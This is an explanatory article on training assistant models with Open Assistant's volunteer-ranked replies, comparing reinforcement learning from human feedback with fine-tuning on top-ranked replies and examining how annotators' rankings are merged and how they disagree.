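# Training open assistant models on crowdsourced replies: reinforcement learning from rankings compared with imitation of the best reply

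## What did Open Assistant collect, and what are the two ways to train on it?

An assistant model is a large language model, a program that predicts text, which developers have trained further so that it answers requests instead of continuing them. People can help with that training by writing good replies for the model to copy, or by comparing replies and saying which is better. Open Assistant, a volunteer project that gathered data from January to November 2023, did both. Willison (2023) described it as an attempt to crowdsource an alternative to ChatGPT, OpenAI's commercial assistant. Anyone can download the data, which includes the volunteers' rankings of competing replies to the same prompt. This makes the project well suited to testing whether a model gains anything from the rankings that it would not gain from copying the top-ranked reply.

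### One prompt, three replies

OpenAssistant's documentation for its first dataset includes the sample prompt "Why can't we divide by 0?" Suppose three volunteers answer it. One explains that 6 divided by 0 would have to be a number that gives 6 when multiplied by 0, and that no such number exists (reply A). Another admits to not knowing (reply B), and the third asserts that the answer is 0 (reply C). Other volunteers then rank A first, B second and C last.

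Imitation uses only reply A. A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far. Training on reply A changes the model's internal numbers so that the tokens of A become more probable after this question. This is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training of a language model to predict, token by token, the replies in a dataset. In top-reply SFT, developers use the ranking only to select the best-ranked reply to each prompt, so the training set doesn't include B and C or show how narrowly A won.

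Preference training trains on the comparisons between replies, in this case that A beat B and both beat C. It aims to produce a model whose replies people would rank highly, whether or not they resemble A word for word. Reply C is useful here as an example of what to avoid. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use people's preferences to train a reward model, which gives any reply to a prompt a numerical score. They then train the assistant to produce replies that score well.

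Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that imitation works on single tokens, while preference training works on whole responses. The two can therefore treat a small error differently. If a model reproduces every word of reply A except the "no" in "no such number exists", it has matched almost all of the reply it was trained to imitate. But its answer is false, so someone ranking it would put it near the bottom.

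The mathematics of SFT fits on one line. *How Far Can Camels Go* (2023), a study of instruction tuning on open datasets, gives the quantity that training makes as small as possible, the loss, in a form equivalent to this:

$$L = -\sum_j m_j \,\log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

Here $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, $t_{<j}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters $\theta$, gives to that token. The mask $m_j$ is 1 if the token belongs to an assistant reply and 0 if it belongs to a prompt. The model receives the prompt as context, but training does not reward it for predicting what the prompter wrote, because developers want it to answer questions rather than compose them. Lambert describes this masking as standard practice, and the Open Assistant team also used it.

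Suppose a reply has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The probability of the whole reply is their product, 0.09, and the loss is $-\ln 0.09$, or about 2.41. If training raises the middle probability to 0.6, the product rises to 0.27 and the loss falls to about 1.31. Lowering the loss is therefore the same as making the human's reply more probable. At every step of SFT, the model predicts the next token from the words the human wrote, never from its own earlier predictions (practitioners call this teacher forcing), so SFT doesn't train it to continue its own text.

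### OpenAI's three stages

Open Assistant took its training recipe from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied three training stages to the language model GPT-3 and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgement.

The contractors first wrote demonstrations, or exemplary answers, and SFT on roughly 13,000 prompts trained GPT-3 to imitate them. They then ranked four to nine machine-written outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on these rankings. Finally, the assistant replied to about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored those replies, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) trained the assistant to write higher-scoring replies, with a penalty for straying too far from the SFT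 model. The team could then collect new rankings of the improved model's outputs and repeat the last two stages.

Liu, Shi and Sun's (2026) survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still presents this as the typical pipeline. One reason they give for going beyond demonstrations is that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

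RLHF of this kind starts from a model that has already been through SFT, so the practical comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by preference training. Preference training must improve the model enough to justify collecting the rankings and the added complexity.

### How volunteers built the conversation trees

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the Open Assistant dataset, OASST1. Kilcher (2023) announced its release on 15 April 2023 in *OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!* and reported that it held more than 600,000 human-generated data points. These include judgements as well as texts.

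The data are conversation trees. Each tree starts with an opening prompt, and one or more assistant replies branch off from it. Follow-up messages from the prompter's side can branch off from those replies, and so on. Any path down from the root is a conversation with alternating turns. The team called the two roles "prompter" and "assistant" and kept the word "user" for the volunteers, who could play either role.

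The website split the work into single tasks, so no volunteer had to carry on a whole conversation. The tasks were writing an opening prompt, replying as the assistant, replying as the prompter, labelling a message and ranking a set of replies. Volunteers could pick a type of task or take one that the site drew at random, with weights that favoured whatever was in short supply. The project kept the work even of people who did one task and never came back. Volunteers completed more than 625,000 tasks.

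Writing as the assistant was the hardest task because a decent answer often meant looking things up, though many people reported enjoying it most. People wrote so many opening prompts that the team had to run a lottery to choose which ones would grow into trees. Of the 66,497 trees in OASST1, 52,159 consist of a single prompt that the lottery had not yet selected.

Labelling and ranking are separate tasks, but the dataset's headline statistics make them easy to confuse. A labeller marks whether a single message is spam or breaks the guidelines, and rates it on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, creativity and politeness. A ranker compares two or more replies to the same message and puts them in order. The 461,292 "quality ratings" that the project advertises are labels on individual messages. The dataset records rankings as one number per assistant reply, which gives its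 place among the other replies to the same message. That number comes from a consensus ranking, which the team produced by merging several people's rankings with a voting method.

The settings the team published with its paper called for three reviews of each message and three rankings of each set of replies. They aimed for nine messages per tree, at most five levels deep, and allowed at most two replies to any message. Ranking two replies gives only one comparison, whereas OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine outputs at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. The settings changed during collection, so the sets of replies in OASST1 may differ in size and in number of rankers.

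OASST1 has 161,443 messages in 35 languages from over 13,500 volunteers. Of these, 91,829 are from the prompter's side and 69,614 from the assistant's. The team counts 10,968 trees as complete, meaning that they have all their messages and have been through moderation. These trees, which the team recommends for most training purposes, hold 92,365 messages, a little over half of the total.

### The rules for ranking

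Rankers worked from written guidelines that put factual accuracy and helpfulness first. They had to rank a reply that admitted ignorance below a correct one and above an incorrect one, which is why reply B ranked above reply C. They also had to mark down replies that lacked necessary warnings, were hard to read because of bad formatting, or hid the answer in unnecessary detail. Their personal beliefs and the length of a reply were not supposed to affect the ranking.

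Under these instructions, volunteers were supposed to rank replies by how well they met the project's standard, not by personal taste. The same document instructed the writers to be polite and concise, to present only verified information and to offer at least two viewpoints when someone asked the assistant for an opinion. A model that learned perfectly from the rankings would learn this standard to the extent that volunteers understood and applied it.

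It is hard to know how far they did, and the project gave contributors mixed signals about length. In its guidelines, it told rankers to ignore length and writers to keep replies concise. But the team also put a progress bar under the text box for writing assistant replies, to encourage longer messages.

On the ranking page, volunteers could also mark all the replies as factually incorrect. A ranking alone doesn't record this, because some reply always comes first. Top-reply SFT trains the model on whichever reply came first, so if all three answers to the question about zero had been wrong, the model would have been trained on the least bad of them.

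### Points, moderators and pasted answers

Nobody paid the volunteers, so the site gave them points, levels and leaderboards, with more points for harder tasks. Much of the reward came later and depended on other people. A writer could keep gaining points for an assistant reply if others judged that it was not spam and ranked it highly, and could lose points if others voted it down. Rankers therefore had some influence on what writers produced next.

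Moderators had a "Trollboard", which sorted volunteers by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received. They could delete a single message or everything a person had submitted. Deleting a message also removed every message below it in the tree, including good ones. To check the moderation, Kilcher and colleagues ran an automatic toxicity detector over 74,781 messages in five languages. Deleted messages scored higher than retained ones in all six categories. However, average scores were low in both groups, and the team points out that moderators also removed messages for false statements or bad grammar, which a toxicity detector cannot measure.

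ChatGPT was already in wide use, and pasting in its answers was an obvious way to earn points. The guidelines forbade this, and the team banned people it caught and ran automatic searches for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model". The team concedes that some machine-written text will have got through.

### People wrote the replies that people ranked

Open Assistant's procedure differs most from OpenAI's in who wrote the replies. Open Assistant's volunteers ranked replies written by other volunteers, whereas OpenAI's contractors ranked outputs of the company's own models, mostly the SFT models and sometimes models already trained with PPO.

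That matters because, during PPO, the reward model scores text that the assistant has just generated. Researchers call such text on-policy, meaning it comes from the model being trained. OpenAI's reward model had learned from comparisons between texts much like those it would later score, whereas Open Assistant's had learned mainly to distinguish careful volunteers' replies from careless ones. A language model may make mistakes that careless volunteers do not.

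Kilcher and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work. They hypothesize that it partly explains why RLHF gave them less consistent gains over SFT than OpenAI had reported. They trained the reward model on rankings of volunteers' replies for convenience, since they were already gathering those rankings to control quality, filter spam and select subsets of the data, and could reuse them with no extra effort. They planned to collect rankings of their own models' outputs to test the hypothesis.

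If anything, this arrangement helps imitation, because the top-ranked reply is a human demonstration ranked above at least one other. OpenAI collected its demonstrations and ranked outputs separately, but in OASST1 the same replies can serve both methods. This makes OASST1 suitable for comparing them, though the comparison is not quite even because the data are closer to what SFT needs than to what a reward model needs.

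OASST1 labels 8,576 of its messages, about 5% of the total, as synthetic rather than written by people. It also contains pasted ChatGPT answers that nobody caught.

### Who the volunteers were

The 13,500 contributors were not a broad sample of humanity. A small number of heavy users contributed a large share of the data, so their tastes presumably influence it more than anyone else's. English and Spanish together account for about 71% of the messages in OASST1. The project grew out of the English-speaking open-source community, and well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning publicized it.

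Information about the individual volunteers comes from an online questionnaire that the team announced on the project's Discord server. It received 270 responses, equal to about 2% of the volunteers. Of the respondents, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. The paper's limitations section applies these figures to "the annotators" in general. The survey can't support that, because people chose whether to answer and the team expected active members to answer more often. But active members also produced most of the data, so the survey may describe the people who wrote most of the messages better than it describes the volunteers as a whole.

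Of the respondents, 95% were glad to have taken part, but only 59% agreed that the messages they saw while rating or ranking were of really high quality. Around 41% found the tasks repetitive.

### What the second release added

Willison noted that Yannic Kilcher, the project's founder, announced its end in a video of 24 October 2023. The organizers could claim success because other teams had trained on the data, but they could no longer justify the effort of running the servers and the moderation. The repository for the final dataset, OpenAssistant's *oasst2* (2023), dates from 24 December of that year.

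OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)* covers everything up to 5 November 2023, almost seven months more than its predecessor, OASST1. A fair comparison uses the files of trees that the project marked as ready for export. The OASST1 file holds 10,364 trees, fewer than the 10,968 complete trees reported in the paper.

| | OASST1 | OASST2 |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to | 12 April 2023 | 5 November 2023 |
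| Trees ready for export | 10,364 | 13,854 |
| Messages in those trees | 88,838 | 135,174 |
| All trees | 66,497 | 70,642 |
| All messages | 161,443 | 208,584 |

The number of ready trees grew by about a third, and the number of messages in them by about half. The total number of trees barely changed, and fewer prompts were waiting in the lottery, which suggests that volunteers spent the later months finishing conversations rather than starting them. Chinese messages more than doubled, from 4,962 to 11,205, while the share of English fell from 45% to 41%.

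OASST2 contains the same kind of data as OASST1, in the same tree format with one rank per assistant reply. The release lists no separate collection of rankings of the project's own model outputs. Anyone who uses it should check the deletion flags, because the documentation describes the ready trees as free of deleted messages, but its statistics for that file show 4,376 of them.

### Win rate and Elo

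To find out whether one way of training works better than another, researchers usually show a judge, either a person or another language model, two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. A system's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins, so a rate of 50% means the two systems are evenly matched.

A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the opponent. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They preferred the same InstructGPT model 71% of the time when GPT-3 received some worked examples along with each prompt. For most of their results, Ouyang and colleagues used one fixed opponent, their largest SFT model, because its performance was near the middle of the models they compared.

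Elo ratings, which come from chess, put many systems on a common scale. Each system has a number, and the difference between two numbers gives the expected win rate:

$$P(X \text{ beats } Y) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_X - R_Y)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of about 64%, a lead of 200 to 76% and a lead of 400 to 91%. By the same formula, InstructGPT's 85% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 300 points. Small gaps on a leaderboard mean less than they seem to, since a 20-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only 53%. The predictions depend only on differences between ratings, so adding 500 to every rating would not change them.

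Elo is useful because it can compare two models that were never matched against each other, through opponents they have in common. But it assumes that one number per model is enough. If X usually beats Y, Y usually beats Z and Z usually beats X, no set of ratings can fit the results. The ratings also depend on who judges the matches. Kilcher and colleagues report several scores for their models, including an Elo rating for which language models rather than people chose the winners.

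## How do several annotators' rankings become one?

Open Assistant was set to have three volunteers rank each set of replies, and they did not always agree. The team had to merge their rankings into a single order, the consensus ranking, because both training methods depend on it. Top-reply SFT trains on the reply ranked first, and a reward model is trained on which reply in each pair ranked higher.

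When three volunteers each pick a favourite between two replies, the vote cannot tie, so any reasonable rule puts the majority's choice first. With three or more replies, different rules can produce different winners from the same rankings.

### Ranked pairs

The team used a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. Kilcher and colleagues explain that people's preferences vary too much for them to rely on any one ranker, and that they wanted a merged order as faithful as possible to the individual votes. The method has four steps:

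1. For each pair of replies, count how many annotators put one above the other.
2. Sort the pairs by the number of votes on the winning side, largest first.
3. Go down the list and lock in each result, but skip any result that would close a cycle with those already locked in (A above B, B above C, C above A).
4. Read off the order. The reply that no locked result places below another goes first. Remove it and repeat with the rest.

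Suppose five annotators rank a new set of three replies, again called A, B and C. From best to worst, three annotators rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A.

| Pair | Votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| B against C | 5 to 0 | B |
| A against B | 3 to 2 | A |
| A against C | 3 to 2 | A |

Ranked pairs locks in B over C, then A over B and A over C. None of these creates a cycle, so the merged order is A, B, C. Reply A is a Condorcet winner, meaning it beats each rival head to head, and ranked pairs always puts such a reply first.

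### The same votes can also put B first

The Borda count, an older rule, gives a reply one point each time an annotator ranks it above another reply. With three replies, a first place earns two points and a second place earns one. B wins with 7 points, 3 from its second places and 4 from its first places. A gets 6 points from its three first places, and C gets 2.

A reward model fitted to the same votes also scores B highest. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of one reply beating another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. Only differences matter, so C's score can be fixed at 0. The best fit to the five annotators' 15 pairwise votes then gives A about 1.24 and B about 1.55. Those scores imply a 42% chance that A beats B, although 60% of the annotators preferred A. One score per reply cannot match all three pairwise vote shares,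 and B's 5 to 0 win over C lifts its score above A's.

It isn't obvious which answer is right. Three annotators rank A first, but the other two rank it last, while nobody ranks B last. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes Borda as favouring broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority. It also gives the classic objection that bland replies can then beat distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

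Borda is also open to tactical voting. If A's three supporters dishonestly ranked B last (A, C, B), the totals would be A 6, C 5 and B 4, and A would win. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) warn in *Distributional Preference Learning* that annotators have an incentive to vote this way whenever developers train a reward model on pooled votes.

A comparison between imitation and RLHF can mislead if the two methods combine rankings by different rules. If a team used the ranked-pairs winner for SFT but trained its reward model on the pooled votes, SFT in the example would train towards A and RLHF towards B. A difference between the finished models might then come from the rules rather than the training methods. Open Assistant avoided this by also taking the reward model's training pairs from the merged order.

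### Why a Bradley-Terry fit follows Borda

It is no accident that the Bradley-Terry fit agreed with Borda. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of annotators who prefer reply $i$ to reply $j$, and let $r_i$ be the score of reply $i$. If every pair gets the same number of votes, fitting the model means choosing the scores that minimize

$$L = -\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

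At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $r_i$ is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij} = \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

The left side is reply $i$'s Borda points divided by the number of annotators, which is 7/5 = 1.4 for B. Adding $\sigma(0) = 1/2$ to both sides, as if reply $i$ had also faced itself, turns the right side into $f(r_i)$, where $f(t) = \sum_j \sigma(t - r_j)$ is the same function for every reply. Since $f$ always increases with $t$, one reply has a higher score than another exactly when it has more Borda points.

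Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who worked decades before language models, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the result for RLHF. The proof assumes that each reply has its own score, which the fit can set without affecting any other reply. It also assumes that a finite minimum exists, which fails if one reply wins every vote, because its score can then grow without limit. A small penalty on large scores fixes this without changing the conclusion.

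Many developers train on the majority vote for each pair instead of the individual votes, so every $p_{ij}$ becomes 1 or 0. The left side of the equation is then the number of rivals that reply $i$ beats by majority, and ranking replies by that number is Copeland's rule. In the five-annotator example, A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so the order is A, B, C again. Treating a 60% vote as a 100% label changes the reply that the reward model scores highest from B to A.

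Open Assistant used ranked pairs to merge its annotators' rankings into one before it formed any training pairs. A reward model that could assign any score to each reply would reproduce that merged order when fit to those pairs. The Borda result applies to projects that train on every annotator's votes separately, so it does not describe Open Assistant's reward model.

### When the votes form a cycle

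Three annotators can each rank replies consistently and still produce a group preference that forms a cycle. Suppose one ranks the replies A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 2 to 1.

Ranked pairs locks in the first two results it considers and skips the third. Starting with A over B and B over C gives the order A, B, C. Starting with B over C and C over A gives B, C, A, and starting with C over A and A over B gives C, A, B. All three margins are equal, so the tie-break alone decides which reply comes first. Kilcher and colleagues do not specify a tie-break in their description of the method.

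Borda and Copeland both produce a three-way tie here, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives the replies equal scores. A tie seems to reflect what the annotators thought better than the strict order that ranked pairs must return. With a strict order, SFT on the top reply would train the model to imitate an arbitrary reply as if the annotators had preferred it.

Halpern and colleagues discuss the maximal lottery, which assigns each reply a probability instead of picking a single winner. The probabilities are chosen so that a reply drawn from them does at least as well on average as one drawn from any other probabilities. In the perfect cycle, each reply gets a probability of one third. In the five-annotator example, the lottery always picks A, because A beats both rivals. A training method called Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to whole models by looking for the model whose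 replies do best against those of any competitor.

### What the merged order leaves out

After merging, a reply that won 2 to 1 looks the same as one that won 3 to 0. A Bradley-Terry model fit to the separate votes would give the 2 to 1 result a score gap of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, which corresponds to a two-thirds chance of winning, but would make the gap for the 3 to 0 result as large as it could. OASST1 includes the merged ranks but not the votes behind them, so later researchers cannot tell the two results apart.

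With only three rankers, even the full votes are weak evidence of what volunteers as a whole prefer. If 60% of all volunteers would prefer reply A to reply B, a random panel of three has a majority for A only about 65% of the time. If volunteers are evenly split, a quarter of panels will still be unanimous. Some of OASST1's top-ranked replies presumably came first because of who happened to rank them.

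Rankings also don't show how strongly each person prefers one reply to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information is a small nuisance to them, but it could decide whether the poorer minority can afford college. The majority's votes go against mentioning the grant, although mentioning it would do more good in total. The researchers also prove that no algorithm that uses only comparisons can always rank replies by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

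Collecting more than one comparison from each person can help. If everyone makes only one, a population that is indifferent between two replies produces the same 50-50 split as one that is strongly divided. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart, under certain assumptions about the structure of people's preferences.

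### Near-duplicate replies

The same five annotators now also rank a fourth reply, A′, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of A. They all place it directly below A, so the rankings become A, A′, B, C for three annotators and B, C, A, A′ for the other two.

The Borda totals are now A 11, B 9, A′ 6 and C 4. A has overtaken B, although every annotator still ranks the original replies in the same order. A gained five points from being ranked above its copy, A′, while B gained only two. The winner of a Bradley-Terry fit to the pooled votes also changes from B to A. Ranked pairs gives A, A′, B, C, which keeps the original three replies in the same order as before. Tideman's 1987 paper was about this property, which he called independence of clones.

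The problem is likely to be worse for replies from a language model, because repeated samples often give the same answer in different words. Open Assistant's replies came from different people, so close copies were probably rarer, except where volunteers pasted answers from ChatGPT.

One fix is to weight each reply in the Bradley-Terry fit, giving lower weights to replies that have many close neighbours. Halpern and colleagues prove that this keeps the scores stable when someone adds a near-copy of a reply. But developers must first choose how to measure the distance between two replies, and the guarantee holds only for that measure.

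### When every annotator prefers a reply and the model scores it lower

So far, each reply's score could be set independently of the others. In practice, a reward model computes every score from the reply's features using one set of parameters, so changing one reply's score changes others too. Sharing parameters lets the model score replies that were not in its training data, but it can also make the model break a rule that every standard voting method obeys.

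In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) tested reward models against two axioms. The first is Pareto optimality, the rule that every standard method obeys, which requires that a reply score higher than another if every annotator prefers it. The second, pairwise majority consistency, is more demanding. It requires that if some order agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores follow that order. Only some voting methods satisfy it, and Borda does not. The pooled fit in the five-annotator example also violates it, because the order A, B, C agrees with every majority but the fit puts B first. Pareto optimality does hold when the scores are unconstrained.

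It can fail when the score is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features. Ge and colleagues give a counterexample with two features, which can be illustrated with three annotators. Two annotators judge a reply by the sum of its features. The third prefers a lower first feature and ignores the second. Reply $a$ has features (2, 1), $b$ has (1, 1) and $c$ has (0, 0). The first two annotators rank them $a, b, c$ and the third ranks them $c, b, a$. Fitting a linear Bradley-Terry model to these rankings gives a weight of about 0.47 on the first feature and zero on the second.

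Suppose each reply also has a near-copy, close enough to it that the fit barely changes. The copy of $c$ has features (−0.01, 0.02). All three annotators prefer it to $c$ because its features add up to slightly more than zero and its first feature is lower. But the model puts almost all its weight on the first feature, so it scores the copy at about −0.005, below the 0 it gives to $c$.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why this happens. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction raises the loss because it contradicts some of them. The disputes therefore in effect limit the size of the weights. Within that limit, the fit depends mostly on comparisons that are frequent or involve large differences in features. A comparison that everyone agrees on has little influence if the features differ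 only slightly.

A more flexible model does not necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a neural network with one hidden layer and a limited number of parameters. They restore it for linear scores by changing the data so that comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and all differences have the same length, but majority consistency can still fail under these conditions.

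Ge and colleagues also designed a voting rule that satisfies both axioms with linear scores. It fills the final order one place at a time. For each place, it considers the replies that a linear score can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most majority wins. The rule requires each annotator's ranking to be one that a linear score could produce, but real people's rankings may not meet this condition. For example, if three replies have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear score can produce only two of the six possible orders.

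That last example comes from Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, who drop the requirement by letting each reply's score depart from the linear formula. They look for the smallest total departure that satisfies the axioms. These corrections exist only for replies in the training data, so the linear part alone must score any new reply. On a real dataset with separate labels from each annotator, their linear part broke the axioms 16% less often than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry fit.

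None of these theorems covers a large neural reward model. The linear results assume that the features stay fixed, whereas developers often train the features too. They are also worst-case results, which prove that some set of replies and annotators causes a failure but don't show how common such sets are. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that unanimity becomes rare as the number of raters grows, so they think Pareto optimality matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles. With three rankers, as at Open Assistant, unanimous votes should be common, though agreement among three people is weaker evidence than agreement among many.

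The Borda theorem is just as idealized, because it assumes that annotators have compared every pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast a public chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models had each been in over 26,000 comparisons on average, with typical reward-model data, where each reply appears in only one. A reward model scores such a reply mostly by its resemblance to other replies. They prove that a neural network can learn the right preference probabilities from enough of this sparse data. But their proof assumes that each reply has one true value and that annotators' judgments differ from it only by random error with a particular distribution.

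The same sparsity limits how much the choice of voting rule could have mattered at Open Assistant. With the published setting of at most two replies per message, ranked pairs reduces to a majority vote. Most of the merging then happens in the reward model, which combines thousands of separate majorities on different prompts.

### How much do annotators disagree, and why?

Kilcher and colleagues report no measure of agreement among their rankers, so the best evidence comes from other datasets. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgements behind two human preference datasets that had been public only in merged form. They measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

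| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of replies | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |

These figures are low. The last row excludes pairs where no one had more than a slight preference, so it counts real conflicts rather than near-ties.

To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read samples of the diverging pairs. The most common factor was length, which contributed to 38% of the cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting and ambiguous prompts each contributed to between 20% and 32%. Errors in a reply contributed to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. Assigning cases to these categories also took judgement. When three of the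 researchers labelled the same 50 new examples from each dataset, they agreed only moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6.

If Open Assistant's volunteers were similar, many of their disagreements were about length, which the guidelines told them to ignore. A majority vote preserves whichever preference about length was more common among the three people who happened to rank the set.

Annotators can also disagree for reasons other than error or taste. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) attributes disagreement among expert raters to their different professional frameworks and norms rather than to demographic background. Despite their expertise, these raters had no consensus that a vote could uncover. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which majority voting under-represented some social groups and the models trained on the results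 inherited the bias.

A split vote also may not reflect real disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers reflect a stable preference, some a weak one that depends on how the question was asked, and some no preference at all. A volunteer who finds two replies equally dull still has to rank them. Preserving that ranking as a "minority view" would be as misleading as outvoting a real minority view.

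Merging annotators' rankings into one treats mistakes and differences in preference alike, so whether it helps depends on the question. When one reply says that 6 divided by 0 is 0, an annotator who ranks it first has made a mistake, and merging usefully removes it. But when two correct replies differ only in length, a large minority of users may want the one that loses the vote.

### Methods that keep the disagreement

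The simplest option is to train on soft labels. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines these as estimates of the probability that people prefer one reply to the other. Developers can get this estimate from the share of raters who chose that reply. If 70% of raters prefer reply A, the training target is 0.7 instead of 1. According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), soft labels have improved predictive accuracy in several settings.

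In a Bradley-Terry model, a soft label can only bring two scores closer together. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the method's main weakness, because a small gap might mean either that everyone finds the replies about equally good or that half the annotators love one and hate the other.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this. They trained one Bradley-Terry model on MultiPref's majority labels and another on every individual vote, which has much the same effect as soft labels. On pairs where the annotators agreed, the first model gave the preferred reply an average 79% chance of winning, and the second gave it 67%. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the figures were 66% and 58%. The second model was less confident on both kinds of pair, but the researchers found that it still treated divisive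 pairs much like agreed ones.

Distributional preference learning gives each reply a range of possible values instead of one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed it to deal with what they call hidden context, meaning anything that influenced an annotator's choice but that the reward model cannot see, such as who the annotator was. In one version the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each reply, and the chance that $a$ beats $b$ is

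$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A divisive reply should get a large $s$. Another version, called categorical, predicts a probability for each of several fixed values.

The researchers tested the method on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. The models were trained without labels showing which instruction applied to each comparison. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in value came from the replies themselves rather than from hidden context. For the mean-and-deviation version, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. The lower combined share showed that the method had detected the conflict between the two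 instructions.

The researchers then tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. The categorical version did so for 32.1% when replies were judged by their average score, but for only 13.4% when they were judged by the low end of their range. Accuracy at picking the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The benefit therefore came from being cautious about divisive replies, which the distribution made possible. These figures describe the reward models' scores, not the behaviour of assistants trained on them.

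Zhang and colleagues built distributional reward models to identify pairs on which annotators disagreed. These models scored 0.16 higher than standard reward models on AUROC, a measure of how well a model separates two groups. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

In the mean-and-deviation version, comparisons alone cannot determine the size of the uncertainty, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues prove that two extra judgements about individual replies are enough to determine it, for example whether a reply is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent. If those thresholds are set at 0 and 2, and 84% of people would call a reply acceptable and 16% would call it excellent, its mean and standard deviation must both be about 1.

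With these added labels, their method outperformed the alternatives they tested, both in predicting preferences and in training assistants with PPO, on four datasets including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so some of the improvement may come from information already in those models. Open Assistant's volunteers rated individual messages for quality on a five-point scale, and these ratings could serve as human labels instead. But OASST1 doesn't include the individual rankings, which the method also uses.

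A different approach keeps a single label per pair but gives some annotators more influence than others. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) uses the spectral meta-learner, which estimates each person's reliability without an answer key, from how closely their answers match everyone else's over many questions. The resulting labels are typically more accurate than those from a majority vote or any single annotator. The paper also considers minority groups whose feedback consistently differs from the majority's.

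Accuracy in this sense assumes there is a right answer. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* notes that how labels should be combined depends on the assumptions made about annotators' errors. If people differ in taste, a weighting scheme may give less influence to those with unusual tastes, as if they had been careless. The method also needs annotators who have answered many of the same questions. That would have been hard to arrange at Open Assistant, where thousands of volunteers chose their own tasks and three of them ranked each set of replies.

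## How does a ranking become a training signal?

A merged ranking covers only the replies that volunteers have read. During reinforcement learning, the assistant writes thousands of new replies, too many for people to rank, so developers need the reward model to score them based on the rankings. Newer methods, of which DPO is the best known, train the assistant on the rankings directly.

### A language model that outputs one number

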